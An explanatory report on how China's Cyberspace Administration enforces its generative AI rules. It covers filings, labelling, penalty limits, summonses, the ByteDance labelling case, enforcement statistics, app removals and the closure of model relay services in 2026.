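# How the Cyberspace Administration of China enforces its rules on AI services

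## The rules the CAC enforces and the penalties it may impose

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's national internet regulator and the main regulator of AI services open to the Chinese public. It writes most of the rules for chatbots, image generators and AI companions, reviews many of these services before launch, and acts against companies that break them. The agency is also a Communist Party body under a second name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on a site that follows Chinese legislation, lists the agency under its Party name as a principal drafter of the country's basic internet law. The police, the industry ministry and other departments have powers over the same services, and six of them joined the CAC in issuing the main AI rules of 2023.

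Local cyberspace offices in the provinces and cities, which sit below the national CAC, do most of the work on individual companies. The Administrative Penalty Law, which binds every Chinese agency that imposes penalties, by default gives a case to the authority at the place of the violation, at county level or above (China Justice Observer, *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)*, 2021). So when an official account calls a case national, the word usually describes the campaign or the announcement, and a local office made the decision. It is often unclear which office. Jin (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, describes a Beijing company whose app uploaded records of what users installed and deleted, and demanded unnecessary storage access when they used its AI avatar function. Jin attributes the resulting correction order, warning and fine to "the cyberspace departments", a phrase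 that covers every level from Beijing down.

### What a public AI service must do

The central text is the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, but not to companies and laboratories that only use such technology internally. Most enforcement concerns three duties in the Measures or related rules: filing or registration together with a safety assessment, content control, and labelling.

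Article 17 requires a safety assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". The phrase comes from 2018 rules, which, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, cover forums, blogs and chat rooms and still set the safety assessment procedure for AI services. In practice, a generative AI service also needs a separate filing of its own. A product that combines a chatbot with search and ranking algorithms therefore needs both the algorithm filing and the generative AI filing, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*. The company submits the generative AI filing to the provincial office, and the national CAC completes it.

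Filing (bei'an) is more demanding than registration (dengji). To file, a company submits a security self-assessment, and it receives a filing number at the end of the process. An app that calls a model that has already been filed needs only to register with a local office. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the Chinese system with the United Kingdom's public register of government algorithms. It concludes that the Chinese system functions as pre-market approval, because a company that fails to meet the requirements may be unable to launch. The paper describes registration as mainly record-keeping, without prior approval of the substance.

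Sun (2026) reports in *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* that, by the CAC's latest count, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. There were 133 new filings and 224 new registrations in September and October, so registration is now growing faster. A public service that needs one of these procedures but has completed neither is unregistered. Yin and colleagues warn that unregistered services risk a CAC sweep and a takedown, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content.

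Article 4 bans output that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contains violence, pornography or harmful falsehoods. Article 9 gives the provider the responsibilities of a producer of online content. This burden is heavier than a host's because the provider cannot simply blame the user who typed the prompt. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal output to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise adjust the model, and report to the authorities. The provider must also restrict or cut off users who use the service for illegal purposes.

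Separate rules on labelling have been in force since September 2025. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, these rules require both a visible or audible notice that AI made the content and a mark in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. Before listing an app, distribution platforms must also check whether it generates content with AI and whether its labels are complete.

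Providers of AI companions have further duties under rules on human-like interaction services that took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must assess safety and report to the provincial office before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provincial office reviews these reports every year. If a provider skips the assessment, the office may set a deadline for completing one and inspect the company on site.

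### Article 21, step by step

When a provider breaks the Interim Measures, Article 21 requires an office to look first for a penalty in another law or administrative regulation, and to apply it if there is one. The article names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, but the penalty may also come from others.

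Where those texts do not cover a violation, the office may warn the provider or issue a notice of criticism, and order it to correct the violation by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the case is serious, the office orders it to suspend the service. Article 21 contains no fine of its own. Under its second paragraph, the police handle breaches of public order and the courts handle crimes. In the criminal case over Alien Chat, a companion app, the trial court cited the Interim Measures to treat "generating" pornographic text as "making" it, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The court sentenced one operator to four years in prison and another to eighteen months. Both appealed, and a Shanghai court heard the appeal in January 2026.

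The draft that the CAC published for comment in April 2023 included a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 for providers that refused to correct a violation or committed a serious one, but the final text dropped it. The amount was already about as high as the CAC could go, because the Interim Measures are a ministry-level rule and Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law limits the penalties such rules can set. If a statute already punishes the conduct, a ministry may only fill in details within the statute's limits. Otherwise, it may create warnings, notices of criticism and fines up to a cap set by the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council (2021) set that cap at RMB 100,000, or RMB 200,000 where a violation has harmed life, health or financial safety. Higher fines need the State Council's approval.

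The 2026 rules on human-like services allow fines up to the cap. They too require the regulator to apply other laws first. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the regulator may warn or criticise the provider, order it to correct the violation and have it stop signing up new users. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, the regulator may order it to stop the service and fine it RMB 10,000 to 100,000 (about US$1,500 to 15,000). The fine rises to RMB 100,000 to 200,000 if the violation has endangered life and health with harmful results. These sums are trivial for a large company. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays subsidies of up to RMB 1 million for a single registered algorithm, ten times the ordinary cap on fines.

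The suspension in Article 21 is harder to classify. The Administrative Penalty Law counts an order to suspend business as a penalty, and its Article 13 does not include that penalty among those a ministry may create by itself. Where no statute backs the order, it is either a penalty that the Interim Measures could not lawfully introduce or a corrective measure that resembles one. The second reading is also awkward, because the State Council told rule-makers in the same notice not to introduce penalties under the name of other measures.

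### Fines under the Cybersecurity Law

The large fines are set by statute. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, Fang calls it the main parent law for China's content rules and notes that the amendment raised the liability of platforms that fail to police content or cooperate with regulators. The ranges of fines below cover the articles most likely to apply to an AI service. They come from the English translation *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

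| Article and violation | Opening fine (RMB) | After refusal, or in more serious cases (RMB) | Gravest consequences (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69: failing to stop, delete, record or report prohibited content, or ignoring an order to do so | 50,000–500,000, optional | 500,000–2 million | 2–10 million |
| 61: neglecting basic network security duties | 10,000–50,000, optional | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million if severe, 2–10 million if exceptionally severe |
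| 62: leaving a known security flaw unrepaired or unreported | None, warning only | 50,000–500,000 | As under Article 61 |
| 64: serving users who have not given their real identity, where the law requires it | None, correction order only | 50,000–500,000 | No higher range |

Article 69 matters most for chatbots and image generators. Its maximum fine is RMB 10 million (about US$1.5 million), and the managers responsible may be personally fined up to RMB 1 million. In the middle and upper penalty ranges, the CAC may also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke the company's licence. App stores that knowingly continue to offer software with prohibited content face the same range of penalties.

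It is less clear how well Article 69 fits AI output. The duty behind it covers information that users publish, which suits a social network better than a model that writes its own answers. The law refers to other statutes for cases where someone publishes banned material themselves. An office can avoid this problem by first ordering the provider to stop transmitting the material, because disobeying that order is itself a violation.

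The amended law has no article on a missing AI filing or a missing label. A company whose only violation is failing to file its chatbot may therefore receive a warning and a deadline under the second half of Article 21, unless the office finds another violation. For serious violations involving personal data, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, far above any fine in the AI rules.

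### How an office chooses within these ranges

Since June 2023, the CAC's provisions on enforcement procedure have governed how an office opens a case, gathers evidence, hears the company and reaches a decision. A second set of provisions covers how severe the penalty should be. The CAC issued it on 26 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025), and it took effect on 1 August. MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025) lists its five tiers: no penalty, reduced, mitigated, ordinary and aggravated. According to the news site Huanqiu (环球网), the rules call for a heavier penalty when a violation seriously endangers content, network or data security, or seriously breaches the rules protecting minors.

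The law also provides a firm basis for leniency. Under Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law, an office must not punish a minor violation that the company corrected in time and that did no harm. It may also waive the penalty for a first violation that did slight harm if the company corrected it. The amended Cybersecurity Law expressly refers to these provisions. The State Council's notice also encourages leniency by banning quotas for fines and asking agencies to publish lists of violations they will excuse. An office may therefore be following the law when it does not fine a company that has fixed its chatbot.

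### Formal penalties and other measures

Under the Administrative Penalty Law, an agency imposes a penalty when it punishes a violation by reducing the violator's rights or adding to their obligations. Article 9 lists the types of penalty: warnings and notices of criticism; fines and confiscation; action against licences; orders restricting, suspending or closing a business; and detention. Other laws and administrative regulations may add other types.

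A warning is a formal penalty, although the company pays nothing. The CAC must have a legal basis for it and follow proper procedure. The company may state its case beforehand and may apply for review or sue afterwards. Under Article 70 of the Cybersecurity Law, violations of that law also go into public credit records, so a warning may still damage the company's reputation with customers or investors.

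The list does not include correction orders. Article 28 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires an office to issue one when it imposes a penalty, but an order issued without a warning or a fine is not a formal penalty. A summons (yuetan), a meeting at which officials tell a company's head what to change, is not a formal penalty either, although the Cybersecurity Law provides for it and requires the company to comply. A summons may force a company to rebuild its product, but because it is not legally a penalty, the company does not get the rights of defence and appeal that come with a warning, the mildest formal penalty.

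Whether the removal of an app is a formal penalty depends on who orders it and on what basis. A local office that closes an app under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law imposes a formal penalty. An app store that delists a companion app for lack of a safety assessment is carrying out its own duty under the 2026 rules, which requires no penalty decision. A company may also withdraw its own app after a summons without any penalty decision. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, the national CAC notifies other bodies to take technical measures against services from abroad, in effect to block them, and this is not a penalty on the provider either. When an office tells a store to take an app down, the instruction is a formal penalty only if the office issues it to punish the provider under a provision that allows it. A public notice that an office has "handled" (chuzhi) an app does not show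 whether the office imposed a penalty, because the CAC uses that word for all of these outcomes.

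## Summons, warnings and fines

### How a summons works

The CAC's rules on the summons concern news websites. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services (2015)* lists them as a ministry-level rule of ten articles, issued on 28 April 2015, in force since 1 June that year and still valid. The CAC and its local offices had already held some trial meetings, which led to corrections, according to MLex's *China’s Internet regulator publishes rules on handling online news service providers* (2015). Under the rules, officials meet the company's head or editor-in-chief to give a warning, point out problems and order corrections. A company may be summoned for, among other things, handling complaints too slowly or making illegitimate profits from publishing or deleting news, according to Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship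 by Interviewing Internet Companies*.

Under the rules, the office tells the company in advance why it is calling the meeting and arranges the time, place and who will attend. At least two officers take part, show their credentials and keep a record. They explain what is wrong and what the company has to change. The office later assesses whether the company has made the changes, and it may bring in an outside body to help. A company that fails this assessment faces a warning, a fine, a suspension or the loss of its licence under the laws on internet news. If it keeps breaking the law after several summonses, the office must punish it more heavily. The office may also make the summons public.

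An AI company that publishes no news falls outside these rules. The broader legal basis is Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law, as numbered in the original 2017 text. It allows government departments at provincial level or above to summon a network operator's legal representative or head if they find a considerable security risk or a security incident has occurred. The operator must then make the changes they require and remove the danger. The article leaves the procedure to other rules, so the 2015 text is probably still the best guide to what happens at the meeting.

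The clause does not fit AI enforcement well. City and district offices are below the level it names, so they must base a summons on another rule or on their general duty to supervise. It is also debatable whether a missing label on an AI-generated video is a considerable security risk. But a company gains little by raising either point, because the same office can usually open a penalty case instead.

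Cyberspace offices find violations by AI services through inspections, complaints and campaigns, which often overlap. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI as part of Qinglang, its series of time-limited national clean-up drives. It opened a special channel for public complaints, according to 新华社's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Jiangsu's office set up its own channel for five kinds of violation, including missing labels and the poisoning of AI data. Beijing's office combined platforms' self-checks with routine patrols, technical screening and follow-up of leads. Guangdong's office used technical patrols, manual review, on-site supervision and summonses. 新华社 describes these summonses as disciplinary, although they are not legal penalties.

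Offices often want AI companies to make technical changes. In the same campaign, Zhejiang's office had companies improve how their systems judge the meaning of text and run frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a fix still works. Offices also make such requests without a summons. According to 每日经济新闻's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), Zhejiang's office gave major platforms individual compliance advice, and Guangdong's held regular meetings with platforms and followed up with the operators of several apps one by one. The CAC's summons totals probably leave out much of this contact.

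If a company ignores a summons, the office needs a legal basis for any further action. A refusal to correct a violation may lead to suspension under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, and often raises the fine under the Cybersecurity Law. After finding pornography and other content harmful to minors in AI characters on several platforms, the CAC said in a notice of 2 September 2026 that platforms that refused to correct the problem would face a warning, a fine, removal from app stores or closure. An office may also summon and warn a company in the same case, without waiting for a refusal, as happened to ByteDance.

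### The ByteDance case

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced measures against three products of ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, after inspections found that they did not label AI-generated content effectively. The products were Jianying, a video editor that is the Chinese version of CapCut; Maoxiang, or Catbox, which lets users create virtual characters and interact with them; and Jimeng, or Dreamina, which generates images and video (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*).

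TechNode reported that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules. At the CAC's direction, local cyberspace offices summoned the platforms' operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and took action against the staff responsible. Only the warnings are clearly formal penalties against the companies.

These measures are close to what Article 21 of the Interim Measures provides for a first violation. The labelling rules set no penalties of their own and refer to other laws. The Cybersecurity Law does not cover missing labels, so to fine ByteDance under it, an office would have had to find another violation, such as a failure to deal with prohibited content. The notice is too short to show whether the offices considered this. It is four sentences long in GMT8 Press's translation, *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms*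 (2026). It cites no particular article, and it does not describe the missing labels or set a public deadline for correction.

It is also unclear what happened to the staff. Jiang writes of "strict penalties on responsible personnel", while TechNode refers to "stricter accountability". Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) likewise reports penalties for individuals without naming them or giving the type of penalty. The local offices may have imposed formal penalties on managers. However, a September 2026 notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China about a different AI company used the phrase 从严处理责任人 ("deal strictly with those responsible"), which there reads most naturally as part of an order to the company to discipline its own employees. If the April notice used the same phrase in the same sense, ByteDance may have punished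 the staff itself.

The CAC did not announce a fine against ByteDance. Reuters noted that the statement gave no details of the penalties, and the translated notice introduces the measures with "such as", so the list may be incomplete, but none of the reports on the case suggests that the company paid anything.

Before it acted against ByteDance, the CAC had already enforced the labelling rules against a group of mobile apps. It announced that action on 25 November 2025, less than three months after the rules took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* records all three measures in that case, but the ByteDance notice mentions no removals.

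### Jiangsu and Chongqing

Local offices also act against much less well-known AI companies. Regulators in Jiangsu summoned a generative AI provider for failing to comply with registration requirements, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens*. English-language reports often use "registration" for both the filing and the lighter local procedure, so the company may have lacked either one.

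Companies easily get this duty wrong. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, describes a company that added a question-answering function to its product by calling a model through an API, a connection between programs. The model's developer had already filed it, and the company assumed that this filing covered its product too. During a special inspection, the local cyberspace office disagreed and required the company to file or register, and to correct the violation.

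The procedure such a company needs depends on what it has done to the model. According to 朱 and 吕, writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a knowledge base normally does not change the model's filing status, so the app only has to register. Substantial retraining may turn it into a separate model that needs its own filing. No public rule sets the amount of fine-tuning that requires a new filing. A company summoned over a missing registration may therefore find that it needs the more demanding filing.

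国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) requires apps already online to display the name of the model they use, with its filing number or the app's own launch number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. An inspector can therefore easily spot a missing number without visiting the company.

Local regulators in Chongqing went beyond a summons and penalised four AI providers. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* takes this from a half-yearly enforcement update, which cited both the rules on generative AI and the Cybersecurity Law. The latter allows fines, but it is unclear whether any of the four providers was fined.

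### How many companies the CAC summons, warns and fines

The CAC publishes annual national totals only for internet enforcement as a whole. In 2025 its local offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That is about eleven summonses for every fine. The CAC repeated these figures in a report on internet law published on 28 April 2026, the same day as the ByteDance notice. Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026) adds that the authorities shut down 9,637 websites and apps in 2025.

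The totals for 2024 were much higher. Offices summoned 11,159 websites and platforms and warned or fined 4,046, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies law enforcement in cyberspace* (2025). The CAC combined warnings and fines in that figure, so the ratio of summonses to fines for 2024 cannot be calculated. DLA Piper's *China recent enforcement trends* (2025) adds that the CAC ordered 585 websites to suspend or update functions. DLA Piper presents the totals as enforcement of personal data and cybersecurity law, while Xinhua's account also covers harm to minors, online violence and disinformation.

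The CAC has not yet published a total for 2026. It released its 2024 and 2025 figures in the February after each year ended, so the next set would come in early 2027.

In the second quarter of 2025, authorities in Guangdong summoned 87 platforms, issued 19 warnings and fined 12 operators, according to MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025). The cyberspace regulator in the city of Changsha issued 259 summonses and penalised 15 companies during 2025, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*.

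| Area and period | Summonses | Formal penalties | Summonses per fine | Summonses per warning or fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2024 | 11,159 | 4,046 warnings or fines | Unknown | 2.8 |
| China, 2025 | 5,811 | 1,646 warnings, 521 fines | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Guangdong, April–June 2025 | 87 | 19 warnings, 12 fines | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Changsha, 2025 | 259 | 15 companies penalised | Unknown | 17.3 (per company penalised) |

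The ratios in the last column are much lower than eleven to one. Nationally, there were fewer than three summonses for each warning or fine in both years, even though the number of summonses fell by nearly half. Guangdong's figure is almost the same. The 2025 ratios are low estimates, because adding warnings and fines counts a company twice if an office imposed both. If every fined company had also received a warning, the ratio would be 3.5 nationally and 4.6 in Guangdong.

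Changsha's office relied far more on summonses, or at least reported them differently. Its figure is for meetings, while the national figure is for websites and platforms, so a company that the office summoned three times may count three times.

The ratios do not show how likely a summons is to end in a fine. The categories may overlap, since the ByteDance case involved both summonses and warnings. An office can also fine a company without summoning it first, and a case may run from one year into the next.

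It is also uncertain how well the ratios describe AI enforcement. The CAC's review of 2024 covered AI services launched without the required procedures and personal data violations by apps, according to MLex's *China Internet regulators targeted app-data violations, AI in 2024* (2025). But the CAC does not appear to have published a separate count of summonses, warnings or fines for AI. The closest figure is the more than 14,000 AI products that offices handled in the first phase of the 2026 campaign. The CAC did not say how many of these cases involved a summons, a warning or a fine.

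### Fines on AI services

No cyberspace office appears to have published the amount of a fine imposed on an AI service for breaking the AI rules. The ten cases that the CAC published on 15 September 2026 suggest that one reason is that the authorities use orders and warnings instead. Two of the cases concerned AI services, and neither ended in an announced fine. The authorities ordered a company in Sichuan to take its mini-program offline because it had no AI labels and had not met the safety assessment requirements. A company in Jiangsu that gave users access to several AI models through its websites had also skipped the safety assessment, and it received a warning and a correction order. The other eight cases concerned hacked websites, malicious code, data leaks or personal information, and local offices imposed fines in six of them.

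The cases also differed in their legal basis. In all six cases with fines, the Cyberspace Administration of China cited at least one statute, such as the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law. In the two AI cases, it cited only ministry-level rules, which can support at most small fines. The fine against the Beijing company with the AI avatar function fits this pattern because it was for misusing personal data.

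Breaking a statute does not always lead to a fine, though. In 2025 Guangdong's office removed an AI app for producing vulgar audio and text. It also found that the operator lacked the cybersecurity management system and emergency plan that the Cybersecurity Law requires, but it only issued a warning for this. At the time, an office could fine a company for neglecting these duties only if the company had refused to correct the violation or the neglect had caused harm. Since January 2026, the law has allowed offices to impose a fine immediately for a first violation.

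The CAC often leaves out the amounts of fines in other fields too. It gave none for the six fines in its September notice, two of which came with separate fines on the managers directly responsible. So even if an office does fine an AI company, the public may not learn how much.

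## Removal of apps and unregistered AI services

### Early removals in 2023 and 2024

At the end of July 2023, about two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services from its app store. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), a note from the law firm Han Kun, describes the removal without naming Apple, but the notice it quotes matches the one Apple sent to developers. The South China Morning Post reported that Apple removed more than 100 such apps from its Chinese store on 1 August.

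Apple told the developers that their apps included content illegal in China. It cited tighter rules on generative AI and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for media that algorithms generate or alter, and wrote that such apps needed permits, including a licence from the industry ministry. The passages of Apple's message that developers and lawyers published do not mention an order from the CAC. A source close to the regulators, cited by TechNode (2023), gave a different reason, saying that the apps fell short of standards for collecting and using data and would need "a long time" to return.

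At least one app, the Chinese company iFlytek's chatbot Spark, was back the next day, after the company said it had updated the app. iFlytek had its own model and could fix whatever was wrong. OpenCat, a popular app that ran on ChatGPT, had no ministry licence and was unlikely to get one, because OpenAI did not offer its models in China.

Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that in the first half of 2024 the CAC and other local authorities punished several operators of websites that resold access to ChatGPT. Chongqing's office named a small studio that ran more than ten websites and had offered ChatGPT without a safety assessment. It summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately. Neither step is a formal penalty. OpenAI was also about to block connections to its models from China, starting on 9 July,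 so resellers were set to lose their own access.

### Who takes a service offline

The Chongqing office dealt directly with the operator. A local cyberspace office can do this when a service has skipped its safety assessment or filing, or when its output breaks the content rules. The Interim Measures set no waiting period before the operator may apply again, so an app that calls a filed Chinese model can register and reopen. If the service also lacks an algorithm filing, it may stay offline longer. Xie and Zhao put the legal time limit for reviewing an algorithm filing at 30 working days, but in 2023 the review usually took two to three months because applicants often had to supply more documents. The police and the industry ministry also had their own safety assessments, which an operator might have to pass.

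A reseller of ChatGPT can't return this way. In the China News Weekly article *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, Meng (2026) quotes the lawyer Shao Shiwei, who sees no fully compliant way to offer foreign models in mainland China. The reseller would have to switch to a Chinese model.

An office may instead approach the app store or the platform that carries the service. In the clearest public example, Apple removed the messaging app WhatsApp and the social media app Threads from its Chinese store in April 2024 and said that the CAC had ordered this over national security concerns (Fortune, 2024). In AI cases the instruction is rarely public, so it is hard to tell whether a store acted on an order or on its own reading of the rules. Whether the app can return depends on why it was removed. A missing filing number is a clear problem that a developer can fix, though slowly, but a developer can do very little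 about a national security objection.

Completing a filing would not have been enough to restore the AI app that Guangdong's office removed in 2025 for vulgar output. Besides the missing security system and emergency plan, officials who inspected the company on site found that the app's content review system was inadequate, according to MLex. The company would have had to rebuild that system before the app could return.

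In the same quarter, authorities in Guangdong worked with the provincial communications administration, the local telecoms regulator, to remove 42 apps from stores and close 27 illegal websites. These totals cover all kinds of internet services, not just AI. A cyberspace office needs the telecoms regulator most when an operator ignores an order or can't be found. Every website hosted in mainland China needs a record with the telecoms authority, which can cancel that record and have the hosting company cut the connection. To return, the operator needs a valid website record as well as any AI filing. If the server is abroad, the authorities can only block access from China.

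Companies sometimes withdraw services without any known order to do so. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew AI companion apps after the rules on human-like services took effect in July 2026, according to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026). These withdrawals probably affected far more users than most of the removals local offices have announced.

### What the 2025 and 2026 campaigns counted

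The largest official figures come from the Qinglang campaigns. The CAC launched a three-month campaign against AI misuse in April 2025 and a four-month one in April 2026. Each had two phases, the first covering AI products and their safeguards and the second covering how people used the products.

According to Wininger's translation in *China Launches Special Campaign*, the first phase of the 2025 campaign aimed to "clean up and rectify illegal AI applications" and to improve labelling and detection. The second phase targeted people who used AI to impersonate others or to spread rumours, false information and pornography, according to China Daily (2025). The table omits the second phase because the CAC's total of 3,500 products covers only the first.

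| Phase | Main targets | AI products handled | Content and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | Illegal AI apps, face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, missing labels | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 items removed, about 3,700 accounts closed |
| 2026, first | Missing filing or registration, weak security and filtering, data poisoning, missing labels | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million items removed, over 26,000 accounts handled |
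| 2026, second | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, paid posting | Over 2,400 websites and apps | Over 5.61 million items removed, action against over 49,000 accounts |

In the first phase of 2026, the CAC also had more than 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets removed from sale or taken offline. The dataset removals fit the CAC's concern in that phase with data poisoning, which is the planting of false or harmful material in training data.

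The wording of the CAC's statement of 6 July 2026 suggests that it did not remove all 14,000 products. The CAC used the catch-all word "handled" for the products and the accounts, but for the goods and datasets it used xiajia, the ordinary word for taking something off a shelf or out of an app store. It could have used xiajia for the products too if it had removed them all. English reports of the 2025 total are just as vague. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* describes the authorities as "addressing issues" with the products, and MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) describes them as "processing" the products.

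An office may have taken any of several measures short of removal. In 2025 the CAC told local offices to cut off the marketing and traffic channels of offending products, which makes a product harder to find but may leave it running. Beijing's office did delist a batch of AI apps in the first phase of 2026. The CAC has not said what share of the national total such removals account for.

The totals also don't show how many products were unregistered. Missing filings were only one of the targets in the first phase of 2026, and the CAC did not break the 14,000 down by violation. That figure could include chatbots with valid filings but weak filters, as well as unregistered ones counted for missing labels.

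Shanghai's figures from the 2025 campaign suggest how large the gap may be. The city's office had about 2,700 AI agents taken down, according to TechNode, but penalised only three services for failing to meet registration requirements. An agent is often a small custom chatbot or character that someone has set up on a larger platform, and one platform may host thousands. The Shanghai office was looking for six kinds of violation, including tools that undress people in photographs and the cloning of faces and voices without permission. If the national total of 3,500 includes Shanghai's agents, they make up about three quarters of it, and most of the total could have come from a few large platforms in one city.

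This also makes it risky to compare the years. The number of products handled rose fourfold between the first phases of 2025 and 2026, but a few more platforms removing agents could cause a rise of that size even if the number of companies breaking the rules stayed the same. The drop to 2,400 later in 2026 is not a reliable trend either, because Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives that figure for websites and apps only, whereas the 14,000 also included agents. The targets had also changed by then. People usually spread fake celebrity videos from accounts, so it makes sense that the number of accounts nearly doubled while the number of products fell.

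### Checks by app stores and platforms

Local offices cannot inspect every app, and the CAC has passed much of the work to the companies that distribute apps. During the first phase of 2026, Huawei added a special check of generative AI filings and labels to its app store. By September, the Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo stores had tightened their vetting of developers and were rechecking apps already listed, according to Xinhua. Google's store does not operate in mainland China, so an Android developer who fails these checks loses a large part of the market.

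Rechecking matters because a check at the time of listing would miss later changes to an app. For example, a developer may submit a plain photo editor and add an image generator in an update, or replace a filed model with a different one.

In 2025 Shanghai's office directed the lifestyle network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the shopping platform operator PDD to remove unauthorised AI products and content. Xiaohongshu and Bilibili also opened channels for reporting harmful AI content.

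It is unknown how well the store checks work. The accounts of them come from the CAC, which has an interest in showing that its campaign achieved something, and omit the number of apps the stores rejected. Stores also have reason to be cautious, since they may face penalties for carrying a bad app and lose little by refusing a small one. They may therefore turn away some legitimate developers, who would have no penalty decision to appeal.

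### Relisting and mini-programs

An app removed from one store may still be available in another, and people who have already installed it may be able to keep using it. The developer can also resubmit it under a new name. Stores can help prevent this by checking the app's filing number against the public lists, but only if the reviewer recognises that the app needs one.

Mini-programs are harder for phone makers to police. These small apps run inside a larger one, such as WeChat, so users never download them from the phone's store and Huawei's check does not apply. The host platform has to find them. Xie and Zhao point out that the 2018 safety assessment rules expressly list mini-programs among the services that can influence opinion. In their reading, the Interim Measures may even cover a test version with enough users. The CAC counted mini-programs in its 2025 total, and in the Sichuan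 case of September 2026 the authorities ordered one offline. The main difficulty is finding them, because they cost little to build and their operators can replace them quickly.

### Did relay services close in summer 2026?

Relay services (zhongzhuanzhan) succeeded the ChatGPT resale sites. They sell access to many models through one connection, often including Claude and GPT, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer in mainland China. Many closed in the summer of 2026, but action by the CAC is only one of several possible causes, and the police cases are better documented than any CAC role.

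In the best-known case, which began in Shanghai, an operator who went by the name Guapi announced in May 2026 that he was closing his relay. He wrote that the police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, that he was out on bail and that he expected a conviction. Another operator told Meng that competitors hurriedly shut down after the news. Because Guapi wrote in May, after his release, the police must have detained him by about 24 April. The CAC announced its campaign several days later, on 30 April, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The public launch therefore can't have prompted the arrest, though the authorities may have been planning both at the same time.

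The police also rely on different law. Shao told Meng that getting around a foreign platform's access controls may count as intruding into a computer system, or as supplying tools to do it, and that the operator of a medium-sized relay could face three to seven years in prison. A cyberspace office, which cannot imprison anyone, would look instead at the missing filing and safety assessment.

On 8 June the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned the public about relays that leak or resell user data, pass off cheap models as expensive ones or hide malicious code. It also acknowledged that some operators are legitimate (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry advised people to choose authorised platforms but did not order relays to close. Its warning mentioned the CAC's campaign (Wang, 2026, *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险*),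 which may be why the two are easily confused.

The only estimate of how many relays closed is rough. *AI中转站的生死一梦* (脑极体, 2026), an article on the business site TMTPost, cites people in the trade who believe that 60 to 70 per cent of the relays that could be found online vanished within three months of May. The article attributes the closures to police or cyberspace offices shutting sites down, frightened operators fleeing, and foreign suppliers blocking the accounts the relays depended on. It gives no figures for any of these causes and notes that no official body has counted the closures.

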